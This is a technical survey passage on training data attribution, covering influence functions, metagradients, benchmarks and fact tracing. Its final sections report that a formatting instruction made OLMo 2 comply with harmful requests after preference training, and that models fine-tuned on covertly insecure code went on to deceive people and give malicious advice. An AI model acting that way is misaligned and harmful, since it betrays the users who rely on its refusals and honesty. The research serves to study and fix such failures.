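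Some of the mistakes must have been due to chance, since the standard deviation between seeds reached two percentage points for some collections at one billion parameters. On several tests, Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions by recording the probability a small model assigned to the right answer than by counting how often it chose that answer. A small model may get every programming problem wrong but still assign slightly higher probabilities to the right answers when its training data helps it learn to program.

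Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, think that such comparisons leave out an important step. For each model size, Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings on every dataset, but developers tune a large model's settings to the data they have chosen. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In one comparison, slightly increasing a small model's learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same dataset.

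Wang and colleagues explain this by considering a single training step, which changes the loss on test text by roughly −aη + bη². Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training text matches the test text, and b depends on how sharply the loss curves. At ordinary learning rates, a dataset with a larger a can rank lower because its b is also larger. At a very low rate, the squared term is negligible and the ranking depends on a alone. They therefore recommend training the small models at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual rate, which they tested on 23 datasets in more than 20,000 training runs. When the small models were trained at the usual rates, their dataset rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with those from tuned larger models. At low rates, the correlation was above 0.92.

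These experiments suggest that researchers can use small models to reasonably predict which large body of text will produce a more capable model. However, the largest models tested had about a billion parameters, and the researchers measured loss and scores on standard tests. Researchers cannot use a model too small to hold a conversation to test whether a change in training text would make a chatbot flatter its users.

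## Estimating the influence of training examples without retraining

An investigator who lacks the resources to retrain a large model, and cannot reproduce its behaviour in a small one, can still estimate what retraining would do. An influence function is a formula that predicts how a model would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight. In its original form, it needs only the finished model and the training data. Statisticians devised it in the 1970s to find data points that distort a fit, and Koh and Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017.

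### Deriving the formula

Training searches for the parameters θ (the model's adjustable numbers) that minimise the average loss over n training examples. Let J(θ) be that average and L(z, θ) the loss on a single example z. If z gets a small extra weight ε, training minimises

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

With ε = 0, this is ordinary training. With ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing z.

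Suppose for now that the model has only one parameter. At the lowest point, the slope is zero:

J′(θ) + ε L′(z, θ) = 0

As ε changes, the best θ has to move to keep this equation true. Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

J″(θ) × dθ/dε + L′(z, θ) = 0

so dθ/dε = −L′(z, θ) / J″(θ). An investigator usually cares about some output f, such as the loss on a test case or the log-probability of a certain answer. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate f′(θ) × dθ/dε.

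A model with many parameters has a slope for each of them, and the list of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇. The second derivative becomes the Hessian H, a table of how the slope for each parameter changes when any parameter moves. Dividing by J″ becomes multiplying by the inverse of H:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient on the right points in the direction in which z's loss rises fastest. Extra weight on z pushes the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a shift in the parameters. The shift is small in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because moving that way would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat. The gradient of f then converts the shift into a change in the output.

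Multiplying by −1/n gives the predicted effect of removing z and cancels the minus sign. Some papers report the effect of giving an example extra weight and others the effect of removing it, so a positive score can mean a helpful example in one paper and a harmful one in another.

Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number θ with the loss (θ − x)². Least squares sets θ to the mean, 4. For the example 10, the slope of the loss at θ = 4 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, and the second derivative of the average loss is 2. The output is θ, so f′ is 1. The influence is therefore −(1 × ½ × −12) = 6. Multiplying this by −1/4 gives a predicted change of −1.5 when the 10 is removed, which would lower θ to 2.5. Removing it actually lowers θ by 2, to the mean of the remaining examples, 2.

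The prediction is too small because the formula extends a straight line from the fit to the full dataset, while the exact fitted value, (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), follows a curve. Removing an example reduces the curvature of the loss, but the formula still uses the curvature from all four examples. When the fitted value is a mean, removing an example x lowers it by (x − mean)/(n − 1), but the formula predicts a fall of (x − mean)/n. The predicted fall is therefore 75% of the true fall with four examples, 99% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000.

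The formula estimates the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their individual effects. It predicts that removing both 3 and 10 lowers the mean by 1.25, but the mean actually falls by 2.5. The error depends on the share of the data removed, so a larger dataset does not reduce it when half the examples are removed.

### Failures in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. A neural network usually has many good minima, and training often stops before reaching any of them. In some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards, and dividing by the curvature there gives enormous or meaningless shifts. Researchers therefore use damping, which means adding a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. They also often replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that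 has no downward curvature for the usual loss functions.

The Hessian is also too big to store. For a language model with 125 million parameters, which is small by today's standards, it has about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it by using iterative algorithms that approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. On a dataset of flower measurements, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, the two methods' rankings of training examples had a correlation of 0.97 with a penalty on large weights and 0.51 without one. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the hardest test image was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22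 in the far larger and deeper ResNet-50.

On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. This result is weaker evidence against the formula than it looks, because the extra training they used to measure the true effect could easily have outweighed the effect of any single image. They removed one of 1.2 million images and trained the finished model for two more passes through the data. When they did the same without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images still changed by 0.68.

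### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between influence-function estimates and actual retraining into five parts. Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained weights. Damping keeps the estimate close to those weights. If the model had not finished training, further training improves its fit to all the data, whether or not an example is missing. The last two parts are errors from the straight-line approximation and from the approximate handling of the inverse Hessian. The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch, and they arise because the formula estimates a different quantity from the one retraining measures, not because of mistakes in the calculation.

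That question starts from the finished model. How would its weights change if it had to do worse on example z, while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible? The answer minimises

(average change in training predictions) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × (distance from the finished weights)²

Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). They compared influence estimates for networks trained on handwritten digits with the PBRF and with the results of two kinds of retraining. The table gives the rank correlations.

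| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The study compared each base network with versions that each lacked one of only 20 examples, so the individual figures are rough, but the pattern is clear. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. That is reasonable when a person will check the results. The PBRF is less helpful to an employer who wants to know whether deleting one manager's ratings would repair a hiring model, because the repair would require retraining.

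Researchers still use both standards. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of examples, evaluates its estimates against the PBRF, while the developers of several newer methods evaluate theirs against retraining.

### Approximating the Hessian or doing without it

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates the PBRF for language models using an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately. For a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC assumes that these two lists vary independently, so two small tables can replace the layer's part of the Hessian. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries, whereas each of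 the two tables has a million. The method then measures the curvature again along the directions that the tables identify, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence. Inverting the result only requires dividing by those curvatures.

TRAK instead compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This can reduce millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. The matrix that TRAK has to invert is then small too. The compressed gradients take up little storage, so an investigator can compute them once and reuse them for thousands of test cases. TRAK usually averages its scores over several trained models, which requires more computation.

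TracIn does without the Hessian. A training step on example z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on a test case q by η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds this up over checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training:

TracIn score = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(q, θₖ) · ∇L(z, θₖ)

If the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 3), their dot product is 5, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the step on z lowers the loss on q by about 0.05. Later steps may undo the effect of an early example, but the TracIn score still includes that effect in full.

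### Following the training run

Unrolling includes those later steps. If one parameter is slightly off at some point in training, a gradient step with learning rate η in a direction with curvature σ multiplies the discrepancy by 1 − ησ. With η = 0.1 and σ = 2, only about 1% is left after 20 steps, but with σ = 0.01, 98% is left. An example's effect therefore fades quickly in directions of high curvature and persists in flat ones. Unrolling calculates this for all parameters at once, and doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum or training to have finished. It is difficult because it uses the model's state at every step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the largest model on which it had yet been done exactly had about 300,000 parameters.

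Their own method, SOURCE, divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant on average within each segment. It estimates them from a few checkpoints, six in their experiments. If a segment has K steps, an example's push in a direction with curvature σ produces a shift proportional to

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

instead of the 1/σ in the original formula. With η = 0.1, K = 100 and σ = 0.001, the original formula multiplies the push by 1,000, but 100 steps could only have multiplied it by about 10. Damping with λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1 gives almost the same answer, 1/(0.001 + 0.1) = 9.9. This gives damping a justification beyond making the Hessian invertible, because it accounts for the limited distance that the parameters can travel in a finite run.

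SOURCE predicted the effect of removing groups of examples better than earlier methods did, especially for models that had not finished training or were trained in several stages. Unlike the original formula, it can estimate the effect of a pretraining document separately from that of a later fine-tuning example. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much computation as influence functions that use EK-FAC.

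*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence exactly. It works backwards through the training run from the final model's output, computing at each step how much the weight given to each example contributed. The result is a metagradient, the gradient of an output with respect to a choice made before training. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for imitation learning, explains that the algorithm saves only a few of the intermediate models and rebuilds the others as needed by repeating the training steps in between. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) had already used the algorithm on models with up to two billion parameters.

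The calculation is exact only for a very small change in weight. Removing an example is a larger change, so the prediction is good only if the effect is roughly proportional to the change in weight. Many standard training procedures do not meet this condition. Developers can often modify them so that they do, but Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that finding a suitable modification can take work. A simpler fix is to train for a few hundred steps and analyse only the rest of the run, but this leaves out the influence of the data used in those first steps.

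### The linear datamodeling score

Removing one example from a large dataset has too small an effect to measure reliably, so researchers now test attribution methods on groups. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they draw random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each one and record its output for a test case. They predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset, as in a datamodel. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many test cases. A score of 1 means that the two orders match perfectly, and a method that guesses should score about 0. With four subsets, for example, predicting the right order except for one swapped pair of neighbours gives

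1 − 6 × (0² + 1² + 1² + 0²) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

where the squared numbers are the differences in rank.

The test takes a lot of computation. Bae, Lin and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained on each one 5 to 100 times to average out the randomness of training, for a total of 500 to 10,000 runs. The test also does not measure whether the predictions are the right size. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC to plot them beside the true losses, because they were of the wrong order of magnitude. Because the subsets are random, a good score on the test does not guarantee that deleting the 50 examples with the highest estimated influence will have the predicted effect. Researchers test that separately by deleting those examples and retraining.

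When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data from an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored about 0.25. When they did the same with the fine-tuning data of Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing.

The comparison is hard on the older methods, which aim to predict the average result over many random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom used the same seed in every run. For a prediction p of an output f that varies with the seed, the expected squared error is

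E[(p − f)²] = (p − E[f])² + Var(f)

The second term comes from the seed, and no attribution method can reduce it. Fixing the seed eliminates the term and makes near-perfect prediction possible, but only for one model. This suits an investigator who wants to know why a deployed chatbot gave a certain answer. A developer choosing data for the next model cares more about the average across seeds, which MAGIC can estimate only by repeating the calculation for several of them.

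### Errors in trajectory methods

Two studies from 2026 tested how well methods that follow the training run work under less favourable conditions. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, and used MAGIC to find which passages taught them to solve problems that combined two operations. In a model with 86 million parameters, the metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, this growth compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵², far beyond the limit of about 10³⁸ in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the growth made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, neither distinguishable from chance.

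MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million parameters, it scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on four windows of 100 training steps. In the smaller model, extending a window to 400 steps lowered the score to −0.08, although that test also used smaller batches. Ilyas and Engstrom's language models had started from pretrained weights, which may partly explain why MAGIC worked over their whole fine-tuning runs.

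Even an accurate ranking of passages did not hold for other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates), the correlation between the old and new rankings was between −0.01 and 0.09. The types of passage were more consistent, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful passages in every run. A developer could therefore learn from one run which kinds of text matter, but would have little reason to delete particular passages before the next.

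The average score for a whole type of passage could also be misleading. The influences of helpful and harmful worked examples largely cancelled out, so their average was close to zero. Yet when Lee and colleagues continued training without any worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. The straight-line approximation applies to small changes, and removing every worked example is a large one. Part of the drop may have come from a lack of practice with the test's layout, which the worked examples shared.

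Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found a different source of error. Several earlier methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that carries momentum from step to step and scales each parameter's update by the size of its recent gradients. They derived a version of the calculation for AdamW, then tested both versions by skipping one example at one training step, completing the run, and measuring the change in loss. The table gives the rank correlations between the predicted and measured changes.

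| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Accounting for the optimiser helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered as much. A higher rate makes each step larger, so a straight line describes it less well, and these errors accumulate until the end of the run. Estimates are therefore least reliable for examples that the model saw early in a long run, as is the case for most pretraining documents. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to measure each example's likely error without retraining. This measure correlated with the actual error at 0.83 to 0.89, so an investigator could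 use it to decide which scores to distrust.

### Costs and software

The fastest method depends on how many outputs the investigator wants to explain. MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model and must be rerun for each output. For one output of the image classifier, it took 15 minutes on one chip, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But the running time of TRAK and EK-FAC hardly rises with the number of outputs, so they become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 outputs. For the 70-billion-parameter model, which would take 10,000 chips about 18 days to train, MAGIC would occupy the same chips for roughly two to three months per output, if it worked at that scale.

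An investigator can reduce this computation by measuring influence on a combination of outputs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that a single backward calculation can handle any weighted sum of outputs. One calculation is therefore enough to find the training examples that make a chatbot flatter its users on average over 500 prompts.

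Explaining each of the 500 answers separately is harder. Chen and colleagues tried to do this with only 50 backward calculations, using combinations of test cases chosen to reveal as much as possible about the individual cases. When they removed 1% of the data, their best method had an LDS of 0.34 on an image classifier and 0.39 on a small language model, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 when they ran MAGIC separately for every case. With 100 calculations, the scores rose to 0.45 and 0.55. This was better than other methods with the same number of calculations, but it was only about half as accurate as running MAGIC for every case, which takes five times as many.

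Software has made the gradient-based methods much easier to run on large models. Kronfluence implements EK-FAC, LogIX works with compressed gradients, and Lee and colleagues used Bergson for their metagradients. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer library that processes examples 3.2 times as fast on average as the fastest of these three. It keeps each gradient as its two lists of factors, rather than multiplying them out, whenever this saves work. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a passage of 512 tokens, the factors contain 4.2 million numbers and the full gradient contains 16.8 million.

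The library ran several methods on a model with 110 billion parameters using four chips. Each speed test covered only 512 training passages, so these tests do not show that searching a whole pretraining collection of billions of passages is practical.

### Whether the methods agree

Retraining a large language model even once to check an attribution is too expensive for most researchers, so they often compare methods on practical tasks instead. The 2025 benchmark DATE-LM tests methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to their sources. In its developers' tests, no method was best at all three tasks, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive.

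Methods that perform similarly on such tasks may still pick out different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's judgement of similarity, or shared words. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately on how to rank the training data. Agreement between different kinds was low and varied with the task, but was stable across models. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that each kind captures a different notion of influence. They did not retrain the models, so they could not determine which kind best predicts the effect of removing data.

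A method that needs less computation can also outperform a more elaborate one. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) swap the training example and the test case in the influence formula. When the output is a loss, this leaves the result unchanged because the Hessian is symmetric. They therefore train one copy of the model briefly towards a piece of text the model generated and another copy away from it, then look for the training passages whose losses differ most between the two copies. This avoids computing a gradient for every training passage.

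To compare methods, Berdoz and colleagues took one training step on the 20 passages that each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. For a small model trained on Wikipedia, the average change was 77% with their method, 68% with BM25 (a standard search formula based on shared words), 10% with TrackStar (which uses compressed gradients) and 9% with randomly chosen passages. This test measures the effect of training on the passages again, so it may favour text that closely resembles the output even if the model did not learn the output from it. They also deleted the top passages from the training data of a second model, trained on books, and retrained it. Deleting the passages chosen by their method raised the loss the most, but they had the resources to test only four generated texts.

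## Language-model behaviour traced to particular examples and rewards

Suppose a chatbot answers that Seattle's Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair, and its training data includes a web page with the same claim. The page supports the answer but may not have caused it, because the fact may also appear on a thousand other pages, and the model would then give the same answer without this one. Lee and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which looks for text that matches an output, from contributive attribution, which estimates how the output would change if the training data were different. Influence functions and retraining tests are contributive. Corroborative searches take far less computation than these methods, so they can cover all of a model's training data.

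### Searching for exact matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a chatbot's output and, within seconds, finds passages that appear word for word in its training data. It works on the OLMo models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data. The data for the largest of the three models covered comprises 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

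The tool uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows each position. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the answer, it looks up where the rest of the answer would fall in that order. The longest match must be at one of the two neighbouring entries, just as a misspelt word would fall beside the dictionary words that begin most like it, so the tool needs only one lookup per starting word. It then discards matches that lie inside longer ones, keeps those made of the rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The tool takes 4.5 seconds to process an answer of average length, about 458 tokens.

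In one demonstration, a phrase from a story in the style of Tolkien turned up in fan fiction about *The Hobbit*. In another, a line of working from a competition mathematics problem appeared word for word in the post-training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it, since a page may quote a claim in order to reject it.

Exact matching also misses text that influenced the model but is worded differently from its output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method at ranking the true source, because each new name broke up the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same kind of search to a model's moral judgements. Of the matching text,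 86% was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. This is partly because decisions are short, but the matches do little to explain them.

### Text that states a fact and text that makes it more likely

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured how often supporting text and influential text coincide. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text, divided into 365 million passages. They then searched all the passages for each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, using three methods. BM25 searched by shared words, Gecko by similarity of meaning, and TrackStar by similarity of compressed gradients.

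The researchers judged each method's ten highest-ranked passages in two ways. They used a separate model to check whether any of the passages stated the fact. They also measured influence by giving the finished model one more training step on a single passage and recording the change in the probability of the right answer.

| Method | Facts stated in at least one of the top ten passages | Average change in the probability of the answer |
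|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The word search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those already known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

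Many influential passages supported a good guess. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, it was a biography of an American professor with the same first name. The model may have predicted an Ethiopian city from Shumye's Ethiopian name, without having learned anything about him. Other results were noise, such as a podcast about comics and video games for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

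Like Berdoz and colleagues' test, the extra training step measures how a passage would change the finished model, not how it affected the model during pretraining. Sentences that state facts may therefore have mattered in pretraining despite their low scores. Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar ranked these sentences higher as model size and training time increased.

Tracing wrong answers can reveal faults in the test as well as in the model. For 28.5% of 1,592 answers marked wrong, at least one of the top ten passages found by tracing stated the model's answer, and many of these answers were defensible. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park.

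In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to find facts that a model had learned from identifiable sentences. They trained a small model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, except for very common names. The first model got 261 facts right that the second got wrong. Accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, partly because the second model got some new facts right. For instance, removing the sentences that mentioned Warsaw left it with one fewer wrong answer to choose from when asked for the Czech capital.

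For each fact that depended on the removed sentences, the researchers examined the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest. Only 19% of these contained both names, while 66% contained one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly partly because the method adjusts for length, giving a single name more weight in a short text. Sentences with one name are also far more common than sentences with both. The researchers removed both types together before retraining, so the results cannot show which mattered more.

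The same test gave better results for some rules of grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the same construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, though many of the other examples were related, with sentences like "the boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

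### Procedures and stored answers in reasoning

A model that can answer a mathematical question might have stored the answer or learned a way to work it out. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence of each. They used EK-FAC to rank five million pretraining passages by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations. The influence scores covered the working the models wrote out as well as their answers.

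For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential passages 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The answers to many intermediate steps appeared elsewhere in the five million passages, but those passages had less influence.

The most influential passages for mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. A formula or piece of code for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 passages for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A passage that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. This correlation was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. Individual passages also had less influence on mathematical answers than on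 factual ones, which would be expected if the models had learned a general method from many sources.

Ruis and colleagues searched only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data, so they could have missed rare passages containing the answers. They consider this unlikely for such simple sums, since the sample contained relevant answers and the models made little use of them. More seriously, they could not retrain the models without the procedural passages. But they tested the method on fine-tuning data, where deleting the examples it ranked highest lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones. Code was also over-represented among the passages that made correct answers less likely, so the ranking does not imply that adding more code would help.

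Lee and colleagues could retrain their small arithmetic models with parts of the data removed. The model could not do without worked examples, but the data also contained similar calculations described in words and written as code. After random deletion, the model solved 148 of the 200 test problems, compared with about 144 without the verbal descriptions and 139 without the code. Removing simple arithmetic facts lowered the score more, to 126. These results do not refute Ruis and colleagues, because worked examples also demonstrate a procedure. But the verbal and code versions demonstrated it too, and only the worked examples had the same layout as the test.

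Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, found that answer format has a large effect on gradients. They rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and structured data, and compared the gradients of the resulting 35 datasets. Gradients from different tasks in the same format had a similarity of about 0.4, where 1 means that they point the same way, while gradients from the same task in different formats had a similarity of about zero. The pattern held for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and at every stage of training they checked.

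Kim and colleagues then examined which examples were chosen by LESS, a method that uses gradient similarity to select fine-tuning data for a given test. For a multiple-choice test, it picked examples with single-letter answers 3.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. Kim and colleagues studied fine-tuning examples and a simpler measure than EK-FAC, so their result may not apply to the pretraining passages that Ruis and colleagues ranked. However, Ruis and colleagues say that the formatting of reasoning steps seemed to drive some of their correlations.

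### Harmful requests with a word limit

Investigators often want to explain a general habit, which no single output represents well. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced such a habit to preference data and tested the result by retraining. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published the work.

OLMo 2's developers trained the seven-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted answer in each preference pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The versions from before and after DPO both refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the pre-DPO version still refused, but the DPO version complied in 95 of 100 attempts. Other harmless instructions about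 length, tone or format had similar effects.

Xiao and Aranguri described this change using activations, the numbers that a model computes inside its layers as it processes text. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 for which only the DPO version complied, and only when the request included a formatting instruction. For each request, they fed both versions' answers through the earlier model and averaged the activations over each answer. Subtracting one average from the other gave a list of numbers, or vector, and averaging these vectors over all 150 requests gave

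behaviour vector = average of [a(DPO answer) − a(earlier answer)]

where a stands for the averaged activations. As a check, they added this vector to the earlier model's activations while it was answering. The model began to comply with harmful requests that had formatting instructions, but hardly ever with those that did not. The vector therefore captured the habit they wanted to explain.

They then calculated a similar vector for each of the 378,000 preference pairs:

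pair vector = a(accepted answer) − a(rejected answer)

A pair's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the behaviour vector. If the behaviour vector were (2, 1), a pair with the vector (4, 2) would score 1 because it points the same way, one with (−1, 2) would score 0, and one with (−2, −1) would score −1. The actual scores ranged from 0.59 to −0.63. In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected answer refused. In the lowest-scoring pairs, it was the other way round.

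Finally, they altered the data and repeated the preference training, starting from the earlier model. They measured the rate of harmful answers to 120 real users' requests that combined a harmful task with a formatting instruction.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
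| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The swap suggests that many of the pairs had the wrong answer marked as better. These labels came from GPT-4o rather than from people. It had graded several models' answers to each request against a list of criteria, and may have given some harmful answers high marks for following the instructions.

The 84% reduction is less impressive than it looks. If all 20 models contributed equally, removing every pair that involved any of four models would discard about 37% of the data, compared with 8% for the 30,000 pairs. Different ranking methods also picked out different sets of four. As side effects, swapping labels slightly lowered scores on school mathematics problems, and both swapping labels and removing pairs made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

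Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by this ranking reduced the habit more than removing the same number chosen by gradients or by another model's toxicity ratings. When the researchers removed far fewer pairs, the other two methods did better. Once the behaviour vector was ready, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for toxicity ratings. The retraining is good evidence that the 30,000 pairs together caused much of the habit, but it does not show that each pair contributed or explain the harmful answers that remained.

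It may seem surprising that comparing activations works at all, since the score ignores how training changes the parameters. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive a similar score from the influence function. In place of the loss on a test answer, they use the strength of the model's activations along a chosen vector v. Leaving aside the sign, the influence of a training example is then

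vᵀ J H⁻¹ J′ᵀ g

Here J and J′ describe how the activations respond to the parameters on the test input and the training example, H is the Hessian, and g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. If one ignores the curvature and the differences between parameters, everything between vᵀ and g drops out, which leaves the dot product of v and g. Replacing g with a difference in activations gives

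v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Xiao and Aranguri's score has the same form, except that it uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own and divides by the lengths of the vectors. The derivation explains why the shortcut could work, but it discards too much information to guarantee that it will. In Kowal and colleagues' timings, scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with an influence function, 142 seconds with the formula that includes the model's own answer, and 57 seconds with a simpler version that omits it.

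### Emergent misalignment

In OLMo 2, the harmful pairs resembled the behaviour they caused. The link is harder to see in emergent misalignment, where training a model on narrow harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training models to write insecure code without telling the user, as *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The models then gave malicious advice, deceived people and expressed hostile views in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

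Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second result suggests that the code alone was not responsible. One explanation is that writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user strengthens a harmful persona that the model learned in pretraining, and that this persona then appears in other contexts.

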